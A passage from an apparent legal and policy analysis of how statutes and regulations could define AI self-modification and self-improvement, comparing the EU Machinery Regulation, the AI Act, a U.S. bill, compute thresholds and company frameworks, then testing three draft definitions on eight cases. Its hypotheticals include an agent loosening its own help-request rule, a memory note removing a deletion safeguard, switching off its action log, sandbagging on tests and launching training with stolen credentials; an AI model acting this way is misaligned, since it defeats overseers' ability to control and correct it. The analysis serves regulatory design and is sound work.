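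The words about safety functions greatly narrow this requirement. A packing robot that learned to fill boxes faster would not need the independent assessment on that ground if its emergency stop worked by fixed rules. For the built-in systems, the assessment covers only the learning system that ensures the safety function, so the rest of the machine can follow the usual route.

The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". The term is naturally read to mean that the system keeps learning in use, in which case a manufacturer could avoid the independent assessment by switching off learning before the sale. But if a manufacturer trained the camera system once and then fixed its weights, an authority might argue that its behaviour still "evolved" through machine learning. The requirement would then cover nearly every safety component that contains a trained model. A law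 on AI self-modification that borrowed the phrase would have the same ambiguity.

Annex III, which contains the safety requirements, is more useful to a drafter. The manufacturer must include foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution in its risk assessment and set the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the machine's learning phase.

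That rule contains nearly all the elements of a definition of self-modification. It specifies what changes (settings or rules), who or what makes the change (the machine or an operator), and the effect (a possible hazard). It leaves out approval because nobody's consent makes a hazardous change acceptable. It also applies to the machine's design, so an inspector can find a breach before anyone gets hurt.

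The regulation also limits what a self-evolving machine may do, whatever it has learned. Its control system must not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct the machine at all times. The machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer or user must keep that data for a year.

A person who makes an unplanned change to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard and requires certain new protective measures. If the machine changes itself beyond its limits, no person has modified it, but it fails the safety requirements. A manufacturer that learns of this must correct, withdraw or recall the machine.

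### "Substantial modification" in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the AI Act's term "substantial modification" but defines it differently, as a significant change in how a frontier model is *deployed* that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing model weights and adding a new feature. The definition therefore compares the deployment before and after the change, whether or not the developer planned it.

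A developer could make such a modification without altering the model. Connecting an existing model to customers' bank accounts, for example, would leave the weights unchanged but might well require an assessment. Conversely, a developer could update a public model's weights every week by reinforcement learning without changing how customers used it. The developer could then argue that the deployment was the same and that no substantial modification had occurred. A regulator could reply that each week's version was a new model, which also requires a report, but the bill does not define "new".

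Changes inside a laboratory mostly fall outside the definition, because "deploy" means making a model available to third parties. A model that retrained itself for internal use would not count as substantially modified, however much it changed. The bill addresses this risk separately by requiring large developers to send the Department of Commerce a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summary might reveal a self-modifying model, but only if the developer had identified the risk in its assessment.

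The definition is also somewhat circular. A change is substantial if it makes an assessment necessary, but the developer needs to know whether the change is substantial to know what it must publish. The bill leaves the criteria to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days after enactment to write them. Large frontier developers, defined as those with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish their process for deciding whether a modification is substantial. Smaller frontier developers would have the same duty to report modifications but would not have to publish their process.

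A developer would have to publish a report before or when it deploys the modified model, describing the modification and the results of any risk assessment, but it would not need anyone's approval. The bill therefore treats an unplanned change like any other, unless it amounts to a critical safety incident such as unauthorised modification of the weights.

The bill also uses "substantial modification" in a second sense. Its rule for counting the computing power used for a model includes "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" of an earlier model. Here the phrase plainly refers to training. The defined meaning makes little sense here, because adding a feature to a product may not involve training. The simplest fix would be to write "other training" in this rule and keep the defined term for deployment.

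The four regimes differ as follows.

| Regime | What is compared | Who decides | What happens to an unplanned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | The change with the approved plan, and the new device with the original | The FDA approves the plan; the manufacturer applies it | A new application if the change is significant |
| AI Act | The change with the provider's initial assessment | Usually the provider, subject to later checks | A new assessment if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |
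| Machinery Regulation | The machine's learned behaviour with limits in the risk assessment | The manufacturer, with an independent body for learning safety functions | The manufacturer must correct the machine, or the person who changed it takes on the manufacturer's duties |
| FRONTIER Act | The deployment before and after | The developer, under criteria that an official would write | The same report as for a planned change |

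### Products without a fixed purpose

The FDA's method works for the patient monitor because the monitor has one purpose and the manufacturer can measure how well it serves that purpose. A general-purpose model has neither advantage. People use the same model to write code, translate contracts and ask about their symptoms, and its developer cannot list in advance every ability that the next round of training will change.

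New abilities are the most obvious difficulty. The monitor's manufacturer had to go back to the FDA because of one unexpected ability. A general-purpose model could gain several in a single training run, so its developer might need to submit a new application after each run. The developer could avoid this by writing a plan broad enough to cover any change, such as "to improve the model's usefulness". The AI Act's definition would have the same weakness if a provider described its system's purpose as "general assistance".

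Measurement is difficult too. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will ensure that a gain on one measure doesn't cause an unacceptable loss on another. For the monitor, this mainly means checking sensitivity against false alarms. A general-purpose model might improve at a thousand tasks and get worse at refusing one dangerous request, and an average over all the tests would hide the loss.

If the FDA finds a change plan inadequate, it can authorise the device without the plan, and the manufacturer must then apply again for significant changes. The FRONTIER Act would give no official a comparable power to approve a model before release. Without such a power, the developer of a frontier model could revise its change plan whenever the plan became inconvenient.

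These objections are weaker for a product that uses a general-purpose model for one task. If a hospital uses the model only to summarise discharge notes, the product has a clear purpose, and doctors can count missing medicines and invented diagnoses. The hospital or its supplier could write a useful plan for changes to the instructions, tools and adapters around the model. Writing such a plan is hardest for the developer that trains the underlying model for everybody.

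### Limiting the kind of change

Supporters of change plans can reply that a regulator can limit the *kind* of change even if nobody can predict its effects. The Machinery Regulation already does this. An inspector doesn't need to know every movement a robot will learn in order to check that the robot can't leave its permitted space. The FDA's suggested guardrails for automatic updates are based on a similar idea.

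The software agent that gave itself thirty attempts before asking for help shows how such a plan might work. The company could approve these limits in advance:

- The agent may edit its own tools and saved instructions.
- It may not edit its permissions, its logs or the rule for when it asks a person for help.
- It may make at most twenty changes a day, and must keep the earlier version each time.
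- It may not edit the plan or the tests that enforce it.

The change to thirty attempts would have broken the second limit. The company would not have needed to foresee what the agent might do with the extra attempts, and an engineer could prove the breach from the file's history. The plan would still allow the agent to repair its search tool at night while nobody was watching.

The reply is convincing for scaffolding, where files have fairly distinct functions, but much less so for weights. A plan could specify which weights a system may update, how often and with what data. But even a small adapter can change a model's behaviour across its tasks, so restricting which weights change does little to limit the effects. Confining a robot to a permitted space prevents some injuries whatever the robot learns, but nobody knows of a set of weights that a model could change freely with the same assurance.

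A plan that covers weights would therefore have to limit effects as well. The developer could choose a few behaviours that must not get worse, such as refusing to help with weapons or obeying a shutdown command. It could run hidden tests for them after every update and compare the results with the original version's, as the FDA recommends for devices. These tests would catch the loss of a known safeguard without having to measure everything the model can do, but they would miss a dangerous new ability unless somebody tested for that too.

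A plan of this sort could also define "approval" more precisely in a law on self-modification, since only changes within the plan would count as approved. But a company that wrote its own plan without outside review could permit almost anything, as with a one-line policy on write access. Medical device law avoids this by requiring the FDA to approve both the plan and significant revisions to it. A legislature that wanted the same protection for AI would first have to give an agency the power to refuse plans and enough expertise to know when to use it.

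## Thresholds of size and effect

Most changes that an AI system makes to itself are too minor to be worth reporting, but a few might justify switching the system off. A law could distinguish them by size, measured by the computing power used to make the change, or by effect, either on what the system can do or on how fast its developer produces better systems.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into setting a model's weights. It suits legislators because a developer can estimate it before training ends, and an inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

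The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other training the developer later applies to the model.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just below the limit. A year later it adds reinforcement learning that takes another 1.5 × 10²⁵:

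9 × 10²⁵ + 1.5 × 10²⁵ = 10.5 × 10²⁵ = 1.05 × 10²⁶

The model crosses the limit two-thirds of the way through the second run, and the developer then takes on new duties. If each run started a new count, neither would reach 10²⁶, and the developer could keep adding runs without ever becoming a frontier developer.

Reinforcement learning counts the same toward the compute total whether an engineer or the model itself designed it. But the bill counts only modifications that "the developer applies". If a model used stolen credentials to launch its own training run, a defendant could argue that this compute doesn't count. Counting all the training a model has received, whoever started it, would remove that argument.

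Estimates of training compute are also imprecise. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission accepts figures that are accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer that reported 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations might have used anything from about 7.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.37 × 10²⁶. That margin matters little for a duty to publish a report, but a prosecutor would need better evidence.

### The European one-third criterion

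Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for any other model. The Commission prefers a fraction to a fixed number because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed number would treat identical modifications differently.

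In the example above, the reinforcement learning used a sixth of the original compute. A different company doing the same training would not have become a provider, because it would have had to use more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations to become one. The same change crosses the American limit but stays well below the European one.

The fraction wouldn't apply if the original developer did the training. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that the original provider's later training is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider's existing duties continue, but no amount of further training triggers new ones. A law on self-modification that copied this rule would have a large gap, because the systems that could change a model's weights usually belong to the developer that controls those weights.

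Crossing the European threshold has modest consequences. The new provider mostly has to document its own modification, not the whole model, although it takes on heavier duties if the original model had systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also acknowledges that few modifications currently use enough compute to qualify.

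Under the guidelines, a provider working out whether its model has systemic risk should normally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a model writes 100 private training examples and the provider keeps ten, the provider should count the compute used to write all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety tests, for training reward models, and for training a larger "parent" model whose answers a smaller model learns from.

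The provider can also leave out compute for research that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission presumably had ordinary researchers in mind. If AI agents run the experiments and apply the lessons themselves, the exclusion no longer fits, and the provider might have to count that compute. A laboratory that had automated its research would then report a higher total than one whose staff did the same experiments. The Commission may not have intended this difference, but a legislature could create it deliberately.

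### Changes that a compute count misses

The Commission gives a rule of thumb for the training compute of large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

OpenAI has said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens. For a model with 100 billion weights, fine-tuning on that many tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly a billionth of the original training in the example. Such a run might be enough to weaken a model's refusals, but a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover almost every adapter anyone trains.

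Changes to scaffolding use no training compute. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on repairing software without adding to its model's training compute. Running and testing its agents took plenty of computing power, but none of it updated the weights. Lowering the threshold wouldn't close this gap, so the limit of 10²⁵ in H.R. 10538 has it too. A model that works out new weight values by reasoning, as in Fan and colleagues' experiment, would also add nothing to a count limited to training.

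Compute also becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that more efficient training yields the same capability with less compute, and that developers can derive small, capable models from large ones. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a count of training compute leaves out.

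These objections apply to any law on frontier models, but they are stronger for a law on self-improvement, because research agents' work includes finding more efficient methods. Suppose agents halved the compute needed for a given level of capability. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations could then match an older one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the FRONTIER Act would not cover the newer model. The official in charge could not respond by lowering the threshold, because the bill only allows increases.

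Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover companies that nobody meant to regulate. Raising the threshold solves that problem but does nothing about a dangerous model that needed little compute. Compute is a reasonable way to choose which developers a law covers, but a poor way to choose which of their changes matter.

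### Company thresholds for AI research

A legislature could instead measure what a changed system can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, the company policies that tie precautions to a model's capabilities.

Anthropic's threshold has two parts: whether a model could substitute for the company's own research staff, and whether AI has caused a "dramatic" acceleration in development. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 met neither condition.

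The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, relative to how OpenAI researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be achieving a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

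Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) also has two levels. One applies when people have used a model to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The other applies when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

The three companies are worried about the same things, but a model could meet one company's threshold and not another's. Anthropic looks for a doubling of pace, OpenAI mentions a fivefold increase for its highest level, and Google DeepMind gives no number. OpenAI's lower level is also vague. The company announced an "automated research intern" in September 2026, but its framework would give a court little help in deciding whether an intern that can do several days' work is as good as a mid-career assistant.

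Testing is difficult too. In 2025, OpenAI tested models on tasks that included reproducing published AI research, and Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR had also used to measure human experts. Such tests stop being informative once models do very well on them.

Anthropic had reached that point by early 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so their scores were too close to the maximum to show much. The company therefore based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Such a survey may be a sensible basis for a company's own precautions, since these people use the model every day, but it would be weak evidence in court because the sample is tiny and the respondents work for the model's developer.

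Anthropic also compares new models with earlier ones. It described Opus 5's abilities in AI research as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5, which it had already assessed. The comparison saves work, but small gains can add up unnoticed if each model only has to resemble the last. The FDA avoids this problem with medical devices by also recommending a comparison with the original version.

Even a perfect test of this kind would not be enough for a law on self-modification, because the companies' thresholds measure how capable a model is, not how much a particular change contributed. If a model is already above the threshold, either every later change counts or none does. A statute would have to count a change if it moves a system above the threshold or raises its score by a stated amount, and somebody would have to test the system before and after the change.

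The threshold might also move. Under the AI Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. This keeps the law focused on the leading developers, but a system could improve itself considerably and still fall out of the category because other systems had improved faster.

### Anthropic's twofold test

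Measuring the pace of development avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require judging each change separately. Anthropic's test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of that pace. A single unusually good model isn't a sustained acceleration, and a doubling from hiring more people or buying more chips isn't caused by AI.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the company's internal measures did not show such a doubling. The model was at or slightly above the level of Claude Mythos 5.1 in AI research and remained "far from substituting" for research staff. Anthropic said external testing was consistent with this conclusion.

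METR (2026) did part of that external testing. It considered whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

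METR called its evaluation preliminary and did not try to verify compliance with any Anthropic threshold. It worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. The testing therefore supports Anthropic's general conclusion about the model but does not independently measure the twofold figure.

In November, METR reported a 1.9-fold acceleration, close to a doubling, and attributed most of it to AI. If "most" meant two-thirds of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.6 times the old one. This is below two, as Anthropic said, but a modest error in either number could change the answer.

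#### Measuring the pace

For some of its earlier models in 2026, Anthropic measured the pace of progress with an index that combines many test results into one score. It fitted a straight line to the scores of eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. The later Claude Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the line.

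Someone might have concluded from Mythos Preview alone that development had sped up, or from Opus 4.7 that it hadn't. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of its comparison of the slopes because it was less capable than Mythos Preview and so did not advance the frontier. That choice is defensible, but a statute would have to specify in advance which models to include, which tests to use, and how many months count as "sustained".

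The starting point also matters. If the pace grew by half every year, a company that always compared it with the previous year would never report a doubling, even though the pace would be 2.25 times the original after two years. OpenAI's framework avoids this by always comparing with 2024.

#### Attributing the acceleration to AI

Suppose a developer's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20. Over the same period the developer bought many more chips, and its researchers estimate that the chips alone would have raised the pace to 14. There are at least two reasonable ways to work out AI's share:

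- Dividing 20 by 14 shows that AI multiplied the pace by about 1.4.
- Subtracting 14 from 20 shows that AI added 6 points to the original 10, which makes the pace 1.6 times what it was.

Both calculations start from the same facts, and neither reaches two even though the overall pace has doubled. They also depend on the figure of 14, which nobody can observe because there is no second copy of the company where people had the new chips but no AI. The causes may not be separable. If agents run experiments at night on chips that would otherwise be idle, the extra progress required both the agents and the chips.

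A company could compare teams that use AI with teams that don't, but faster work on individual tasks doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company. Staff may spend the time they save waiting for chips, or working on projects that nobody would otherwise have tried. And if crossing the threshold brought expensive duties, a company would have a reason to attribute any speedup to its chips rather than to AI.

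A legal rule may work better if it measures the total pace of development without attributing changes to a cause. A regulator would learn that development had doubled in speed and could then ask why. The rule would sometimes cover a company that had sped up only by spending a lot of money, but that seems acceptable for a reporting duty.

### The measurement objection

A more basic objection is that the field has no agreed way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, raised it in June 2026, just after OpenAI proposed a federal framework under which companies would evaluate their progress. Khan (2026) argued in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a duty to monitor such progress "cannot bind anyone until the measurement exists".

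OpenAI's proposal would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, set the methods with the developers and others. Khan considers control over these methods the most lasting source of influence in the framework, because whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. If companies supplied the measurements and helped design the tests, a neutral statute could in effect enforce the industry's own standards.

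The objection is convincing against a ban, because a company can't obey a ban on crossing a line that nobody can locate. The three company frameworks differ on where the line is, which shows that experts haven't located it.

A reporting duty can be defined less precisely than a criminal offence. A regulator could ask every large developer for the compute its agents used, the share of research tasks those agents led, and its models' scores on a fixed set of tests, without deciding what level amounts to recursive self-improvement. Poor measurements would make the reports less useful, but they wouldn't expose anyone to criminal liability. Regular reports would also give researchers some of the data they need to develop better measures.

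Khan's own analysis partly supports this reply. She thinks Congress could set up the transparency requirements in OpenAI's framework faster than the other parts, because companies already publish safety frameworks and reports that could serve as templates. But she wants the law to specify what each report must contain, how often companies must file it, who receives it and who settles disputes over redactions. A regulator would also hold a confidential, unredacted version.

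She also cautions against too much optimism about reporting, using the example of a law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it in 2022, nobody had settled which incidents companies must report. An incident triggers the duty to report, so the duty depends on how the law defines an incident. A report due every three months has no such trigger. It therefore seems wise to collect figures on the pace of AI development at regular intervals, and to reserve incident reports for events that a company can recognise, such as an unauthorised change to its weights.

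### Improvement or mere change

The word "self-improvement" suggests that a change must make a system better. That condition is sensible for a law concerned with accelerating development. A model that edits its weights and becomes worse at research has not helped produce a more capable successor, and without the condition the law would cover every failed experiment.

If a law meant to keep AI under human control covered only improvements, it would exclude some of the worst cases. An update might make a model slightly worse at mathematics and much less likely to obey a shutdown command. The model's average score would fall, so the law would not cover the update. It also would not cover an edit that simply breaks a system. A small model in Fan and colleagues' experiment reduced its own accuracy to zero without harming anyone, but the same failure in a model that sorts emergency patients at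 a hospital could harm patients.

Whether a change counts as an improvement also depends on how it is measured. A model that has stopped refusing requests may score higher on a test of helpfulness and lower on a test of safety. If the statute doesn't name the test, both sides in a dispute can produce a score that supports them.

Existing texts often avoid the problem by referring to change. The Commission's guidelines concern a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the FRONTIER Act's clause on unauthorised modification of weights applies whether the model gets better or worse. "Change" alone would be far too broad, because every training run changes something. The Commission narrows it by requiring that the change be significant and affect one of three properties. A law on self-modification could do the same with a list that includes obedience to shutdown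 commands and refusal of dangerous requests, and could count large changes in either direction.

Counting losses also helps when a system does worse on tests of AI research after changing itself, because such a system would stay below any threshold based on those tests. The system might have become less capable, or it might have learned to underperform when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer that only had to report gains would have no legal reason to find out which.

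## Three draft definitions tested on eight cases

How well a definition of self-modification works depends partly on how exact it is, who may change it later, and whether someone can go to prison for breaking the law that uses it. Drafters face these choices in any field.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which depend on a fact people can check, from standards, which call for judgement. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving faster than is reasonable is a standard. The rule is easier to obey and enforce, but it penalises a driver doing 75 on an empty road and allows another to do 65 in fog.

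President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used both a standard and a rule. The Institute for Law & AI compares the order with other measures in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047. The order's main definition was a standard, which covered models that perform very well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security". Its reporting requirements used a rule, a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, until the Department of Commerce could write its own technical conditions. A developer could tell before training whether a model would meet the threshold. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a compute threshold can cover models that pose little risk and miss some that pose more.

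Drafters can combine conditions, and joining them with "or" covers more systems than joining them with "and". The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations *or* used enough compute that the model could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many operations. The final version required more than 10²⁶ operations *and* a training cost above $100 million.

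Only the May version would cover a later model that matches those 2024 models after training with just 4 × 10²⁵ operations, or one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations once computing is so cheap that the run costs $60 million. The May version was written to avoid missing dangerous models, and the final version to avoid covering cheap ones. Likewise, a law on systems that "change their weights or disable a safeguard" would cover far more than a law on systems that "change their weights and become more capable".

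### Who may update the definition

In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, in millions of operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon made the threshold obsolete, so the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A definition tied to model weights could become obsolete in the same way if future systems stored what they learned somewhere else.

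A government agency can usually update a definition more easily than Congress can, and often knows more about the subject. A definition written into a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. Many laws therefore put a general definition in the statute and let an agency write a detailed one.

Agencies aren't quick either. They normally have to publish a proposal, respond to public comments and publish the final rule, which can take several months to several years, and then wait another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. They can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Khan sees a benefit in the slower procedure because public consultation makes it harder for whichever company knows the technology best to influence an agency that keeps revising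 its own standards.

Courts also limit what an agency can do with a definition. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motors" in an energy law included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. A court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading, and a judge might choose whichever reading seems better.

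The same dispute could arise if Congress restricted changes to "model weights" and an agency later decided that the term included adapters. Congress could prevent it by expressly authorising the agency to define the term, but the authority has to be broad enough. For example, permission to update a compute threshold might not let the agency switch to a different measure when compute stops being useful.

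Giving an agency very wide authority has its own risks. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. When the institute wrote, the Supreme Court had only twice struck down statutes for lacking one, both times in 1935, but Justice Neil Gorsuch had proposed a stricter test. Courts also want clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political significance, which could include deciding which AI systems need a licence.

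Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could replace the compute-based definition by rule, but only with congressional approval, according to the legislative summary site Congress Docket. Changes would be slower than if the agency decided alone, but harder to challenge in court.

### Fair notice

A vague criminal law raises a similar problem, because it leaves police, prosecutors and juries to make choices that belong to the legislature. Ogale (2022) notes that the Supreme Court took up vagueness and delegation in three cases within a year of each other, and in two of them struck down parts of the federal criminal code as too vague. The vagueness doctrine matters for the pending bans because the Sanders-Casar bill proposes up to 20 years in prison, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026).

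The classic case is *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a criminal law is invalid if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Oklahoma required contractors on public works to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality", and each day's violation could bring a fine or up to six months in prison. The state's labour commissioner told a bridge builder that $3.20 a day was too little because the current rate was $3.60, but he had found in his own investigation that local employers paid from $3.00 to $4.05. The Court concluded that nobody could tell which of these was the current rate, or where the locality ended.

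The Court treated laws differently if their technical terms are familiar to the people they govern. "Model weights" would probably qualify, because every company that trains models knows the term. "Improves itself" is more like "current rate", because if an agent's score rises on one test and falls on another, its developer can't tell which result the law refers to.

Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), an Illinois village required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs. Flipside, a shop, sued before the village had enforced the rule against it. The Court upheld the rule, partly because it plainly covered some of Flipside's goods. It reasoned that businesses usually consult the law before acting and can often ask the authorities what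 it means, and that imprecision does less harm when the penalties are civil.

A requirement to prove intent or knowledge can also make up for some vagueness. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted business rules that have such a requirement with a criminal loitering ban that had none, and held the ban invalid.

*The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes two cases that resemble problems an AI statute could raise. One law allowed people to possess machine guns "under the authority of" a police department. A court found it too vague to apply to the lead rifle instructor of a state police force, who could not have known whether his position and his supervisor's approval were enough. An engineer whose manager, but not the security team, has approved a training run could be in the same position. Another law banned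 substances "substantially similar" to illegal drugs, and a court refused to apply it where scientists disagreed about whether a substance was similar. Experts disagree at least as much about whether an AI system has become substantially more capable.

Defendants often lose such arguments, because courts presume that statutes are valid and try to read them narrowly before striking them down. The results are also hard to predict. Johnson (2023) argues that the Supreme Court's stated test "hardly explains the outcomes" of its cases. A drafter would do better to remove an ambiguity than to guess how a court would treat it.

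### The three drafts

The three definitions below are illustrations written for this comparison, and none of them comes from a bill.

- Narrow: "Self-modification" means a change that an AI system makes to its own model weights, including any adapter it loads, without authorisation.
- Lineage: "Self-modification" means any change covered by the narrow definition. It also means any material contribution by an AI system to the weights of a later model, or to the data, code, rewards or tests that produce them, if no person examined and accepted the contribution before it took effect.
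- Broad: "Self-modification" means any change that an AI system makes to anything that determines its own later behaviour, if the change lasts beyond the task in which the system made it.

The table applies the three draft definitions to eight cases. The labels "over-inclusive" and "under-inclusive" reflect the standpoint of a regulator who wants to know when people are losing control of a system and when AI is speeding up its own development.

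| Case | Narrow | Lineage | Broad | Record that would settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A throwaway script | No | No | No | A log showing that nothing loaded the file after the task |
| 2. An edit to a persistent memory file | No; misses the rare harmful note | No; misses the rare harmful note | Yes; over-inclusive for most notes | The file's history, and a list of the files each session loads |
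| 3. A rewrite of the agent's own loop that doubles its benchmark score | No; under-inclusive | No; under-inclusive | Yes | The code's history, and the same test before and after with the same model |
| 4. A nightly adapter update from user feedback, with no engineer involved | No; under-inclusive | Yes | Arguable | The job's schedule and approval, and a fingerprint of each night's adapter |
| 5. An approved fine-tuning run on a copy of itself | No | No, if a person examined it | Yes, if the copy replaces it; over-inclusive | The date and scope of the approval, and fingerprints of the tested and released weights |
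| 6. A faster training routine that a person merges after tests | No; under-inclusive as to pace | No, if the person read it; under-inclusive as to pace | No; under-inclusive as to pace | The review record and the test results |
| 7. Data and grades written for a successor | No; under-inclusive | Yes | Probably not; under-inclusive | A record of which model wrote each batch and who checked it |
| 8. Switching off its own action log | No; under-inclusive | No; under-inclusive | Arguable | A copy of the log and its settings where the agent cannot write |

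### Scripts, memory and the agent's loop

All three drafts exclude the throwaway script, which is the right result. The broad draft would cover the script if the agent kept it and loaded it again the next week. The code would be the same in both situations, so an inspector would need a record of what the agent loaded and when.

The memory file shows why the broad draft is hard to use. The draft covers a note that the user prefers metric units, which regulators don't need to know about. But the same file might also contain the note "the user has already agreed to deletions, so don't ask again", which could remove a safeguard from every later session. The narrow and lineage drafts cover neither note, and a broad draft that exempted memory files wouldn't either, so an exemption would have to depend on what a note does.

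Only the broad draft covers the rewritten loop, because the agent changes neither its weights nor anything used to train a model. The Darwin Gödel Machine made this kind of change when it more than doubled its score on repairing software. The broad draft does not require improvement, so nobody has to prove that the score doubled. If a legislature added that requirement, the agent's developer might produce a second benchmark showing almost no gain. The statute would have to name the tests in advance and require the same model before and after the change, since a better model could account for the whole gain.

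### Adapter updates and fine-tuning

In the nightly update, a scheduled program trains a new adapter on users' ratings of the model's answers. The operator set up the schedule months ago. The narrow draft excludes the update because the scheduled program made the change and the operator had authorised it. Yet if users rated flattering answers higher, the updates could steadily make the model more flattering without any engineer watching.

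The lineage draft covers the update because the model's own answers are a large part of what the program trains on, each night's version is a later model, and no person examined the change. Whether the broad draft covers it depends on whether "AI system" includes the training program. A drafter could settle this by adding "or supplies the material for", but the definition would then cover nearly all reinforcement learning.

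IANS quotes Khanna describing what he wants to ban as "AI that can train itself". Of the eight cases, the nightly update fits that description best. His wording would cover a customer-service model with a feedback button, though he presumably didn't have one in mind.

The approved fine-tuning run differs because a person decided on this particular change, so the narrow draft excludes it. The lineage draft excludes it only if that person reviewed the data, the settings and the test results before the new weights went into service. A simple "go ahead" might not be enough. Approval makes no difference under the broad draft, which covers the run if the copy replaces the original.

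### Training code and successors

Suppose an AI system rewrites a training routine so that it runs a tenth faster and produces the same model. A person reads the new code, sees that it passes the tests and merges it. None of the drafts covers this change. That is right for a law about control, because a person checked the change and it doesn't affect the model's behaviour. But a law about the pace of development that used any of these drafts would miss many such changes, and their combined effect could be large. The Whitesides bill would let NIST ask about them whether or not a person had reviewed the code.

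The result changes if the person merged the code without reading it because the tests had passed. The lineage draft would then cover the new routine if the contribution was material, because nobody had examined it. A review record showing only a click on "approve" would not establish whether the person had read the code. The statute should specify whether passing the tests counts as examination.

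The lineage draft covers the data and grades for a successor, as intended, even if a person reads one example in a thousand, because that person hasn't examined the rest. The broad draft probably doesn't cover them, because they determine the successor's behaviour and not the system's "own". A legislature could therefore adopt what looks like the widest definition and still not cover the process that worried Good. Adding "or the behaviour of a successor model" would fix this, but it would also bring in the lineage draft's difficulties about which contributions count.

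### The action log

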